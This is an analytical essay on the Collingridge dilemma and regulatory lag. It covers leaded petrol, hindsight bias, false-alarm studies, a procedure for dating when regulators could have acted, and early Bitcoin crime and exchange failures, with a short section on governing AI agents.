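# Regulating technologies whose risks appear only after they spread: cryptocurrency, social media ranking, ride-hailing and AI agents

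## Why control of a new technology comes too early or too late

The dilemma of control is the claim that a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its harms and hard to change once they are plain. Most writers call it the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, the British scholar of technology policy who set it out in 1980. It applies to any product that spreads quickly, because some of the facts a regulator needs do not exist or cannot be measured until a great many people use the product. Regulators face this problem with cryptocurrency, social media ranking, ride-hailing and AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, such as by running code, sending messages or making payments.

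### A claim about knowledge and a claim about power

The dilemma combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about power, and either could be true without the other. In *The social control of technology* (1980), Collingridge held that early in a technology's life nobody can foresee its social effects well enough to justify controlling it. He also held that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

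Liebert and Schmidt point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) that both halves of the dilemma assume a technology has an early phase and a late one. Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. The dilemma has a way out only if the evidence of harm becomes good enough before change becomes expensive. If that happens a year before, for example, a regulator who is watching has a year to act.

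As a technology spreads among users, firms and places, a process called diffusion, investment, habits and political allies build up around it along with its users, until changing it becomes very expensive. This build-up is called entrenchment. According to the STEPS Centre's *Governing Nanomaterials and Other Emergent Technologies*, it usually happens well before anyone has a satisfactory understanding of the technology's effects on health, the environment or society. Technologies also come to depend on one another. Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track.

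Leaded petrol is one example. About a century ago, General Motors proposed adding lead to petrol to improve performance. Alarmed scientists urged the government to investigate the effects on public health, and workers later died in plants that made the additive, as the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* recounts. Yandell Henderson, a professor of physiology at Yale, told a conference that lead was as serious a menace as infectious disease and that conditions would worsen gradually. The United States still adopted leaded petrol as its main fuel in 1925, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

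Good measurements took another half-century. The American physician Herbert Needleman collected the milk teeth of thousands of children and compared the lead in them with the children's school records. Children on congested streets had up to five times as much lead as children in leafy suburbs, and the average IQ of the more exposed children was four points lower. Mike Sutton writes in a history of the fuel that when the results began to appear in 1979, the Lead Industries Association appealed to Congress to abandon or delay planned legislation. Fuel companies also fought hard to keep the additive. Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* explains that the additive declined partly because catalytic converters, which clean exhaust but are disabled by lead, became standard on all cars.

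The story supports the claim about power much better than the claim about knowledge. Henderson warned about leaded gasoline before it had spread. He did not have Needleman's data, but nobody with the authority to stop the fuel chose to act on the evidence he had.

### Facts that come into being only with use

A governance-relevant property is a fact about a technology in use that would change what a regulator should do about it, such as the fact that car exhaust puts lead into children's bodies. Laboratory tests can find some of these properties before a product goes on sale. Others arise only once people use the product, through scale, changes in users' behaviour, and intermediaries.

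Widespread use makes rare harms visible and creates harms that are absent at a smaller scale. If a product injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of finding even one case, and a single case proves little. Among ten million users, there will be about a thousand cases. Smog is a harm of the second kind. It forms when a city is full of cars, so even a careful inspection of one car would not measure it.

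Behaviour is harder to foresee, because people adjust to a product after they get it. In the textbook example, an engine burns less petrol per mile, so driving gets cheaper, people drive more, and the extra driving undoes up to a third of the fuel saving. Testing the engine will not reveal this rebound effect.

A technology's risks can come from intermediaries, the businesses that develop between it and its users. Bitcoin lets people pay one another without a bank or other custodian, but many users came to leave their coins with exchanges. Those companies did not exist when Bitcoin's code was released in January 2009, so reading the code could not have revealed the risk they posed.

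Once such a property exists, somebody usually has evidence of it. A signal is dated evidence, available at the time, that a governance-relevant property exists. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, points out that the early consequences of a technology may be unknown to everyone or known only to the people closely involved in developing it, a distinction that the usual statement of the dilemma leaves out. Research would solve the first problem and disclosure the second. A signal therefore counts as missed if no one saw it, the wrong body saw it, its holder withheld or misread it, or it reached a body without the power or will to act. Henderson's warning is an example of the last case. The lag is the time between the first usable signal and the first binding rule that addresses it, and for leaded petrol it lasted decades.

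### What Collingridge recommended

Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his book, which contains the remedies. Collingridge was a fallibilist who followed Karl Popper in thinking that human error is unavoidable. He therefore had little reason to rely on better forecasts, and more reason to favour technologies, and decisions about technologies, whose errors would have small consequences. He sought an answer of this kind throughout, and the position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) correctly notes that he did not think the dilemma insurmountable.

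Genus and Stirling draw these recommendations from him:

- Keep options open. A country that gets its electricity from many small plants of several kinds can drop one kind if it turns out badly. A country with a few very large plants has much less room. The price of the freedom is some lost economies of scale.
- Prefer decisions with a low control cost, which is what it costs to correct a decision about a technology once it proves mistaken. Where nobody can estimate that cost beforehand, take the option with low fixed costs, so that a mistake strands less money.
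- Choose technologies that tolerate error, meaning that people can discover and repair a mistake quickly and that the mistake makes little difference to the final pay-off.
- Go on monitoring after entrenchment, for as long as debate is possible, and accept that this may now and then mean reversing a deep commitment.

Monitoring here means that a technology's maker, a regulator or an outsider repeatedly measures it while it is in use. Its usual weakness is that a change in the measurements may have a cause other than the technology. To isolate the effect of a new feature, the maker can withhold it from a randomly chosen comparison group, or holdout, and compare that group with everyone else. Measurement can also go on for years without anyone acting on it. A trigger is meant to prevent this by fixing in advance a measured level at which a stated action follows.

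Collingridge also described several obstacles to controlling a technology. Planners can fall into what he called the hedging circle, in which they forecast generous growth in energy demand to be safe and build supply to match. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, which makes the forecast look correct. Competition narrows the options because rivals race to perfect the same design and stop looking at others. Large units with long lead times and specialised infrastructure raise the cost of changing course. Experts can also become dogmatic, especially where a few of them dominate a field. In his example, the findings of Robert Kehoe, a leading authority on lead, fixed a wrong threshold for safe exposure in the 1930s.

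Some critics say Collingridge treated technology as something outside society that society then tries to steer. He replied that the story of a technology obviously includes its social and institutional side, a reply Genus and Stirling consider a little defensive. The criticism still has some force for products such as social media, where ranking software, company revenue and users' habits change together and it is not obvious which of them a regulator would be controlling.

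A more damaging gap concerns who gets to decide. Collingridge wanted disparate interest groups to share power, each with a veto. But he did not say how to identify the people a technology affects, or how they would gain influence over decisions when others have far more power. Any monitoring scheme faces the same problem, since somebody has to choose what to measure. Genus and Stirling add that small, reversible steps are poorly suited to problems that call for large and urgent change, such as climate change, and they do not claim to have resolved this tension.

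### Where control has worked and where it has not

Taken literally, the dilemma implies that nobody ever controls a technological risk in time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), by the environmental law professor Edward Parson, tests this claim against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it false. Parson keeps the weaker claim that there is a tension between knowledge and control, and asks when that tension is strong. Knowledge depends on whether people understand the risk, its causes and what an intervention would do. Control depends on whether anyone has the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to intervene. Both vary from case to case, and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

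Most of the successes involved new technologies with familiar risk mechanisms. A novel factory process still emits known pollutants, and chemists know how those travel and what they do. Parson concedes that control still lagged, with countries putting millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Advocates of regulation often lost at first, then won as the harm grew and cleaner methods got cheaper. Calling this a success assumes that nothing collapses and no damage becomes irreversible before the rules take effect.

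In nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge of the risks was poorer because serious failures are rare and have complicated causes. Control was stronger because a small number of competent organisations run the reactors, engineers build in several layers of backup, and dread of an accident leaves little political opposition to strict rules. Parson defends the resulting record by comparing deaths from nuclear power and coal. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and projections put later cancer deaths at about 4,000; pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. The comparison supports his case on routine harm but is weaker evidence about even rarer disasters, and he grants that a few decades without one may be too short a test.

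Control has also gone well where the risk came from scientific research. When biologists first spliced DNA between organisms in the early 1970s, some experts feared that a modified organism would escape and cause a catastrophe. Researchers paused the work, assessed it and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Public funders can stop an experiment in a way that nobody can stop a consumer product, and the researchers are few and know one another. Parson acknowledges that this is the weakest of the evidence, because so little was known that the good outcome may have been luck.

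In the worst environmental disputes of the last century, the way a product caused harm was new to science, and the product was often already in wide use. Chlorofluorocarbons were thought benign until chemists learned in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer. A newly found mechanism is uncertain at first, so honest scientific doubt gets mixed up with the doubt that an industry has reason to spread. Existing laws may also not cover the problem at all.

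Control has also been difficult where the risk depends on how people respond to a technology. Parson's examples include the effects of smartphones and social media on driving and on adolescents. These products have general capabilities that people can put to many uses, good and bad. Rules on the product may therefore fail to prevent the harmful uses, while rules on people's behaviour are hard to enforce and can intrude on personal liberty.

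The remaining hard cases are capabilities too diffuse to define clearly. Public debate groups many different activities under one name, so a law written around that name restricts harmless activities and misses dangerous ones. This is why researchers easily worked around clumsy legislative bans on cloning. In 2016, Parson listed artificial intelligence among these cases, along with synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

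Parson describes these six types as a rough sorting, and their boundaries blur, but they shift attention away from novelty. A new technology with an old mechanism of harm may be fairly easy to govern, while an old material with a newly discovered mechanism may be very hard. For the hard types, Parson recommends acting earlier, on weaker evidence, with controls that an agency can later tighten or loosen. This in effect applies Collingridge's idea of control cost to the regulation as well as the technology. It also gives more power to technical agencies and less to elected bodies, a drawback Parson acknowledges.

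### The case against acting early

Many people who write about technology policy think rules that come too early are a greater danger than rules that come too late. They focus on the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Larry Downes's well-known version, in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), is that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Some free-market writers mostly welcome this lag because it lets useful products reach people before a cautious authority can block them.

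Critics of strict precautionary rules argue that requiring developers to show a product is harmless before releasing it amounts to a ban on anything sufficiently new. If some properties exist only in use, as the dilemma implies, no developer can meet that requirement. People who would have benefited from the banned products never find out what they missed, so they don't complain, and regulators hear only from people whom new products have hurt. Supporters of early or "upstream" control also tend to be vague about what they want regulators to do.

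Liebert and Schmidt remark that anyone who took Collingridge's criteria seriously might end up developing no new technologies at all. Regulators also risk addressing the wrong problem. In a House of Lords debate on motor cars in July 1908, a speaker reported a Royal Commission's view that there was no doubt about the dust nuisance (UK Parliament, 1908). The Commission had proposed changing the cars, treating the roads or regulating speed. Dust was a real problem for people who lived beside the road, but a law based on the evidence of 1908 would not have covered smog, which the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit identified in Los Angeles only in the 1950s.

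Some warnings are false alarms. Before physicists switched on new particle colliders on Long Island and near Geneva, a few experts thought the collisions might destroy the Earth. The experiments went ahead and did no such damage. A regulator who acts on every warning will often restrict technologies to prevent harms that would never have occurred.

The worry applies most strongly to bans and licences. It is much weaker against measurement, which doesn't stop anyone from using the product, though it costs money and can intrude on users' privacy. The worry also applies less to Collingridge than his critics suppose, because his remedies favour decisions that a government can reverse, and a permanent ban based on a guess would not meet that standard.

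### Why the question presses for AI agents

AI agents combine several features that made other technologies hard to control. They are general-purpose, their risks depend on what people ask them to do, and the term covers very different products. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, many of the risks of generative AI became apparent only after it was widely deployed.

An AI agent can make tool calls, such as sending an email or making a payment, faster than a person can read them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether emergency switches and rollbacks will always work on such systems. A rollback restores an earlier state of affairs, but some actions are irreversible. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) observes that interacting agents can change strategy in hours or minutes, while human regulatory frameworks evolve over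 years or decades. This comparison is a little unfair to regulators, who can write rules about outcomes that apply whatever strategy an agent adopts, but they would still need to see the outcomes.

Both halves of the dilemma apply to AI agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that autonomy makes them harder to understand and to control. Intermediaries have already appeared. One company may train a model, another adapt it into an agent and a third run the platform on which it works, so it is often unclear which of them should answer for an incident, meaning an event in deployment or testing in which the system caused harm or did something unauthorised that could have. Agents could also become entrenched. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that close human oversight is expensive and removes much of what makes an agent worth buying. A business that has reorganised its work around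 unsupervised agents will therefore have reason to resist a later rule that requires supervision.

Evidence about AI agents is easier to collect than evidence about leaded petrol was. Software can record every tool call, whereas researchers studying lead exposure collected children's teeth. But companies may not keep such records or show them to anyone. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* identifies a perverse incentive: a firm that governs its systems better produces more detailed evidence, which a regulator can use to hold the firm liable.

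## How to date what regulators could have known

A historian who claims that a regulator acted too late has to say when it could have acted and on what evidence. Historians can easily skip this step by quoting an early warning, pointing to the disaster and leaving readers to condemn the delay.

*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), published by the European Environment Agency, an EU body, collects specialists' histories of fourteen hazards, including asbestos, radiation and overfishing. According to its closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, each author had to answer four questions: when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others then did or failed to do, what costs and benefits resulted, and what later decision-makers can learn. Effective action often came decades after the warning, and in some cases more than a century after.

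The authors found the question about costs and benefits the hardest to answer. A history of cryptocurrency, social media ranking or ride-hailing can leave that question out, but the history needs three things the agency did not ask for: who held the evidence, when the technology became hard to change, and what measurement would have revealed the evidence sooner.

### The dating procedure

To illustrate the steps, suppose a cheap room heater goes on sale in 2001. Its seal cracks after one winter and lets carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell, into the room.

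1. Name the governance-relevant property in a sentence that evidence could contradict. "The heater is unsafe" is too loose, because almost any complaint would then count as an early signal. "The seal cracks after one winter and leaks carbon monoxide" is specific enough.
2. Find the earliest evidence that a competent official could have obtained with the legal powers, budget and methods of the time. It need not prove harm, but it must justify some next step, such as paying for a test. In March 2003, fire crews in two cities log a run of carbon monoxide call-outs to homes with the heater.
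3. Record who held the evidence. For the heater, it was the fire brigades.
4. Date the point at which the technology became hard to change. By 2005, landlords have put the heater in half a million flats and are lobbying against any recall.
5. Date the first binding rule that addresses the property. Guidance and voluntary codes do not count. A law requiring a tougher seal takes effect in 2009.
6. Compute the lag, which is 2009 minus 2003, or six years. Then subtract the signal date from the entrenchment date. The result, two years, is how long a regulator had evidence while change was still cheap. If it is zero or negative, the dilemma of control held in full.
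7. Say what measurement would have moved the signal date forward. Testing the air in 200 homes after the first winter would have found leaks in 2002.

The entrenchment date takes the most judgement, because entrenchment builds up gradually. Useful evidence includes failed attempts to change the product, organised lobbying and the number of businesses that depend on the product. But an attempt can also fail because a regulator argued the case badly. A range of years usually reflects this uncertainty better than a single date.

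Evidence inside a company counts toward the signal date only if the law allowed the regulator to demand it. Suppose the heater's maker noticed cracked seals among its returned products in 2002. If the regulator could have demanded those records, the signal date is 2002, even though nobody asked for them. Otherwise, the signal date stays at 2003, and the history should give both dates, because a disclosure law could have given the regulator the evidence a year earlier.

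The measurement in the last step must have been feasible at the time, and somebody must have had a reason to make it. Asbestos passes both tests. The European Environment Agency notes that between 1898 and the 1920s there were clear warnings and calls for studies of deaths among workers, and that the techniques for monitoring workers' health already existed, but nobody used them systematically. Chlorofluorocarbons are a much harder case, since before 1974 nobody had proposed a way for them to damage the ozone layer. Officials in 1960 would have had to make that scientific discovery themselves before they had a reason to measure the damage.

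### Five kinds of missed signal

The heater can also illustrate each way of missing a signal:

- Unseen: nobody tests the air in homes, so the leak shows up in no record.
- Seen by the wrong body: fire brigades log the call-outs, but the product safety regulator never gets the logs.
- Withheld: the maker finds cracked seals in its returned heaters and keeps the finding to itself.
- Misread: doctors see patients with headaches and nausea and diagnose flu.
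- Seen without power or will to act: the regulator knows about the leak, but its law covers only boilers, or its minister does not want a fight with landlords.

A case can involve several of these obstacles, one after another. Its classification should depend on the one that blocked the earliest usable signal, because removing that obstacle would have gained the most time.

The European Environment Agency, much like Demos Helsinki, distinguishes societal ignorance, where nobody has the information, from institutional ignorance, where somebody has it but the decision-makers do not. Neither research nor disclosure helps when officials know about a risk and do nothing. Harremoës and colleagues suspect that a lack of political will mattered even more in the cases they studied than a lack of trusted information.

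Unseen and misread signals are easy to confuse. British officials identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) as a new cattle disease in 1986. The government's early position assumed that cows did not pass it to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. Nobody ever surveyed how many infected cattle without symptoms were entering the food chain, yet the government kept citing the absence of evidence as reassurance. Officials misread that absence, but nobody had first looked for the evidence, so the signal counts as unseen.

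### Hindsight bias

Anyone who dates an early signal already knows what happened later, and this makes the signal look clearer than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments on this problem, which used students in Israel.

Each student read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then judged how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the information in the passage. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had really happened, and each group was given a different outcome. Three of those four groups were reading something false, so any shift they all shared could not have occurred because the report was true.

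In all 24 comparisons across six versions of the experiment, readers who were told that an outcome had happened rated it more likely than readers who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one version, students who read only the passage gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while students who also read that the British had won gave them 57%. On average, reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds readers gave it, and the increase was largest for unlikely outcomes.

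The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In another version, students who thought the British had won rated that fact 5.8 out of 7 for importance, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1.

Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The gap shrank only to 9.2 points, which was not a significant reduction. Another 94 students guessed how students who had not been told the outcome had answered. Those who had been told an outcome overestimated what the others had foreseen by 8.7 points on average.

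Fischhoff grants that some revision is reasonable, because an outcome can teach people something about how such events go. But this does not justify the revisions by students who could not ignore the outcome when he asked them to.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists one successful replication of the effect, with 890 participants, and two failures, one from 2025. The effect may therefore be smaller or less reliable than the original numbers suggest.

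Even so, resolving to be fair gives a historian only weak protection against hindsight. It is safer to use only papers that existed on the chosen date, and to collect everything else that would have reached the same official that month, including reassuring studies and equally urgent warnings about other things. Roberta Wohlstetter, whose book on Pearl Harbor Fischhoff quotes, wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Before the event, the signal is mixed in with many others that point elsewhere.

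### Warnings that never came true

A historian who avoids hindsight bias can still get the wrong answer by choosing only warnings that proved right. The 2001 volume has this limitation because all of its case studies were false negatives, meaning real hazards with early warnings and no preventive action, as Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. An official can use these fourteen histories to measure how long governments took to respond to true warnings, but not to estimate how often warnings of the same quality turn out to be true.

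The agency tried to fill the gap in a second volume in 2013, which has 20 case studies according to IISD (2013), a sustainable development think tank. Hansen and Tickner's chapter in it builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). For that article, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm, and found 88. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later science had given "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not there.

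Only four cases passed. The chapter's list of all 88 gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that no regulator acted on | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
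| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the 1976 American swine flu programme, the delay in approving food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize because of a blight that did much less damage than feared. Later summaries tend to oversimplify the table. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, write that all but four cases were real risks or still undecided, but 24 of those cases were neither.

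Hansen and colleagues conclude that worry about false positives is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may act before the science is certain. Their counts are too weak to support that conclusion. They found four false alarms among 88 cases, but the sample consists of complaints about overreaction rather than warnings, so it doesn't show how often warnings prove false. More than a third of the cases are also unresolved, and some may turn out to be false alarms.

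Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects to how the reviewers sorted the risks. He argues that they labelled some risks "real" because of deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions, or statistical associations that nobody had shown to be causal. Such criteria could make a nonexistent risk look real, so the reviewers would find few false positives. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group writing on the Cambridge Network site, adds that the definition excludes any scare that never led to regulation. The group wrongly says that the reviewers left the safety of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine undecided. They listed that scare as an alarm that no regulator acted on. This lends some support to the group's complaint, because the episode does not count as a false positive even though the claimed link to autism was false and vaccination fell in Britain.

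Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their approach is reasonable for judging regulators, who are not to blame for scares they ignored, but it is too narrow for judging warnings.

A better sample for that purpose starts with warnings, whether or not they proved correct. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, who took 31 health controversies from 1948 to 1971 and checked them decades later. Eighteen of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Valid warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a campaign group. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was true. The sample leaves out warnings that never became controversies, so the share of all warnings that are valid is probably not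 18 out of 31.

Hindsight can also distort how we judge false alarms. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, the epidemic never came, and reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. Hansen and Tickner argue that the programme, though it looks foolish now, was not obviously wrong given what scientists knew. They also mention contrary evidence from a British trial, in which four of six volunteers developed only minor symptoms, and from a monkey study that pointed to a mild disease.

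### How many flags are real

When most warnings are false, even a good monitor can raise mostly false flags. Suppose an agency receives 100 warnings, of which 10 are true. If its monitor flags 8 of the 10 true warnings (80%) and 18 of the 90 false ones (20%), only 8 of its 26 flags, or about 31%, are correct.

If a second check with the same error rates reviews the 26 flagged warnings, it will confirm on average 6.4 of the 8 true ones (80%) and 3.6 of the 18 false ones (20%). That leaves 10 flags, 64% of them true, but the agency now misses 3.6 of the original 10 true warnings instead of 2.

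Using odds gives the same result faster. Before any check, there is 1 true warning for every 9 false ones. A true warning is four times as likely to be flagged as a false one (80% against 20%), so each flag multiplies the odds by four. The odds are 4 to 9 after one flag and 16 to 9 after two.

An agency that is more afraid of missing something can run both checks on every warning and act when either raises a flag:

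| Rule | True warnings flagged, of 10 | False warnings flagged, of 90 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Both checks must agree | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |
| Either check is enough | 9.6 | 32.4 | 23% |

These figures assume that the two checks are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by the other more likely. For the heater, hospital blood tests would be a fairly independent check on the fire brigades' log, but newspaper stories based on the log would not be. If half of the 18 false flags come from a fault that causes the same mistake in both checks, 10.8 false flags remain instead of 3.6, and only 37% of the remaining flags are real.

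The figures also depend heavily on the share of warnings that were true. In Mazur's sample about 58% were, and at that rate a single check with the same error rates would be right about 85% of the time. If a historian collects only warnings that came true, even a bad monitor will appear to raise no false alarms.

A usable signal therefore only has to justify a next step. The fire brigades' log of March 2003 would justify sending inspectors with gas meters into fifty homes, but not banning the heater. That second check would have been cheap and would have settled the matter within weeks.

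## Cryptocurrency: what was visible before the exchanges failed

Bitcoin's designer, an unidentified person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto, wanted people to be able to make electronic payments without a trusted company in the middle. *Bitcoin* (2008) describes the main obstacle, which is that a digital coin is only data, so its owner could spend the same coin twice. A bank prevents this by checking each payment against its own records, while Bitcoin relies on a public record kept by its users.

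An owner spends coins by signing a payment with a private key, a secret number that proves control of the coins, and announcing the payment to the network. Computers called miners gather new payments into a block about every ten minutes and compete to solve a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check. The winner earns new coins. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the previous block, so an attacker who wanted to undo an old payment would have to redo the puzzles for that block and every later one, and overtake the honest miners. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with a tenth of the computing power has less than one chance in a thousand of undoing a payment once five blocks follow the one containing it.

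This design left out two services that most people wanted, exchanging dollars for coins and looking after the keys. A person who loses a key loses the coins, and a thief who copies one can spend them in a payment that nobody can reverse. Exchanges offered both services. They took a customer's money, credited the customer's account with bitcoins, and kept the keys. *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure* (Moore, Christin and Szurdi, 2016) cites a survey in which 73% of exchanges worked this way. Their customers owned a company's promise to pay, so they again had to trust a third party, usually without deposit insurance or a bank examiner.

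### Criminal use

The first property to date is that criminals take payment in Bitcoin because no bank checks who they are.

The best-known early evidence is an FBI intelligence assessment of 24 April 2012, which leaked in May. The FBI warned that if Bitcoin grew it would become "an increasingly useful tool for various illegal activities beyond the cyber realm", quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Leaked FBI Report Shows Concern Over Bitcoin’s Attractiveness to Criminals* (2012). According to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, the FBI had found that criminal groups, including the hacker group LulzSec, bought networks of hijacked computers with bitcoins in 2011. It also noted that Silk Road, an online market for illegal drugs, accepted only bitcoins. It estimated that the entire Bitcoin economy was worth $35 million to $44 million.

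An FBI spokesperson confirmed that the Bitcoin report was genuine and said it was only for law enforcement and public safety staff, according to Softpedia's *FBI Confirms Bitcoin Report but Denies Making It Public*. June 2011 is a fairer signal date than April 2012, the date of the report, because two US senators asked the Justice Department that June to shut down Silk Road, which had opened in February 2011, after a news site described it.

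The FBI could judge the risk early because it had seen the mechanism before. Digital Transactions reported that the bureau based its conclusions on cases involving older online currencies such as e-Gold and WebMoney. This fits Parson's finding that a new technology is comparatively easy to govern when its mechanism of harm is familiar.

The rule that addressed this warning sign already existed in outline. In July 2011 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, had extended its rules on money transmitters to anyone who accepts and transmits "other value that substitutes for currency". Nobody could be sure that this covered Bitcoin until March 2013, when FinCEN (2013) explained that a business exchanging virtual currency for real money was a money transmitter, but a person who merely spent bitcoins was not. Exchanges had to register, run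 an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records and report suspicious payments. The Bitcoin Foundation, an industry body, objected that many of its members could not possibly comply. About 40 businesses had registered by December 2013.

Although this was only guidance, it explained how a binding rule applied, and federal agents enforced that rule within two months. March 2013 is therefore a reasonable end date for the lag, which was 21 months from the senators' letter and 11 from the FBI assessment. In the autumn of 2013, agents shut down Silk Road, which had more than 13,000 listings for controlled drugs, and seized about 174,000 bitcoins, then worth roughly $34 million.

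Newspapers reported that Silk Road had sold over $1 billion of goods. Brito (2013) testified to the Senate that this figure came from multiplying 9.5 million bitcoins of revenue by the exchange rate on the day of the arrest. Bitcoins had been worth far less when many of the sales took place, so the true figure was much lower. A regulator that based its response on the reported figure would have overreacted.

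The dilemma of control did not apply to criminal use of cryptocurrency, because officials had the evidence while the market was tiny and an agency used its existing powers to act.

### Forty exchanges

An exchange that keeps its customers' coins may lose them or close without returning them, and this different risk did the damage. The FBI had evidence of it in the same 2012 assessment. Its analysts reviewed the June 2011 hack of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that was the largest in the world. During the hack, the price on the exchange fell almost to zero and trading stopped. The analysts treated theft mainly as something that would attract more criminals.

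Moore and Christin carried out the first systematic study of Bitcoin exchange failures, *Beware the Middleman* (2013). They took daily trading volumes for 40 exchanges up to 16 January 2013 from a public website, and counted an exchange as closed if it had made no trades for at least two weeks. They then searched a Bitcoin wiki and online forums for reports of hacks, frauds and repayments.

Eighteen of the 40 exchanges (45%) had closed, and the median exchange had lasted 381 days. Nine had suffered a security breach. Five of those had closed, while Mt. Gox and three others were still open. Another 13 had closed without any publicly announced breach. Moore and Christin found evidence about repayment for only 11 of the closed exchanges. Six claimed to have repaid their customers and five had not.

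Their list also makes the end of 2011 a defensible earlier date for the signal. By then, 32 of these exchanges had opened and eight had already shut. An official could have counted them from public pages at the time, and the count would have justified a next step, such as asking the surviving exchanges what they held.

Trading was concentrated at Mt. Gox, which handled 43,230 bitcoins a day, about three-quarters of the average daily volume of all the exchanges still open. The median exchange handled 290 a day.

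### Two models that disagreed about Mt. Gox

Moore and Christin modelled exchange closures and breaches separately. The closure model estimates how each characteristic changes an exchange's risk of closing at any moment. Each doubling of daily volume cut that risk by 16%, a statistically significant result. A breach multiplied the risk by 2.36, but with only nine breaches this could have been chance (p = 0.13). How strictly the exchange's home country applied anti-money-laundering standards made no measurable difference. An average exchange had about a 29% chance of closing within a year, according to the model.

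The breach model estimates the probability *p* that an exchange has suffered a breach, from its daily volume *V* in bitcoins and its age *M* in months:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −4.304 + 0.514 × log₂(*V*) − 0.104 × *M*

Moore and Christin do not state the base of the logarithm for volume, but base 2 reproduces their published examples and natural logarithms do not. Take an exchange that is a year old and trades 275 bitcoins a day. The base-2 logarithm of 275 is 8.10, so the right-hand side is −4.304 + 4.165 − 1.248 = −1.39. Raising *e* to that power gives odds of 0.25, or a probability of 20%. The same steps give the other rows:

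| Exchange | Bitcoins a day | Age in months | Right-hand side | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly typical | 275 | 12 | −1.39 | 20% |
| Large | 5,570 | 12 | 0.84 | 70% |
| Mt. Gox's volume, at one year old | 43,230 | 12 | 2.36 | 91% |
| Mt. Gox at its real age | 43,230 | 30 | 0.49 | 62% |

In the closure model, Mt. Gox, the largest exchange, had 0.49 times the baseline risk of closing, even with its 2011 breach counted against it. This placed it among the exchanges least likely to close, although it was also among the most likely to be robbed.

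The two models' results concern different events, and customers can lose money in either, so they should not be averaged into a verdict of moderate risk. The amount at stake also matters. If customers' deposits grow in line with trading, Mt. Gox held about 150 times as much as the median exchange. Even at half the median exchange's risk of closing, its customers' expected loss from a closure was more than 70 times as large. A regulator with one examiner should therefore have sent that person to Mt. Gox first, to check whether the exchange still had the coins it owed, which neither model measures.

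These estimates are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The data cover only 40 exchanges, and the confidence interval for the effect of volume is wide, so each doubling could raise the odds of a breach by anything from 18% to 185%. Mt. Gox had already suffered a breach and was one of the cases used to fit the model, so 91% is not a forecast. The effect of age was not significant, and it is also odd, since a longer life should give thieves more chances. The row using Mt. Gox's real age depends heavily on this effect.

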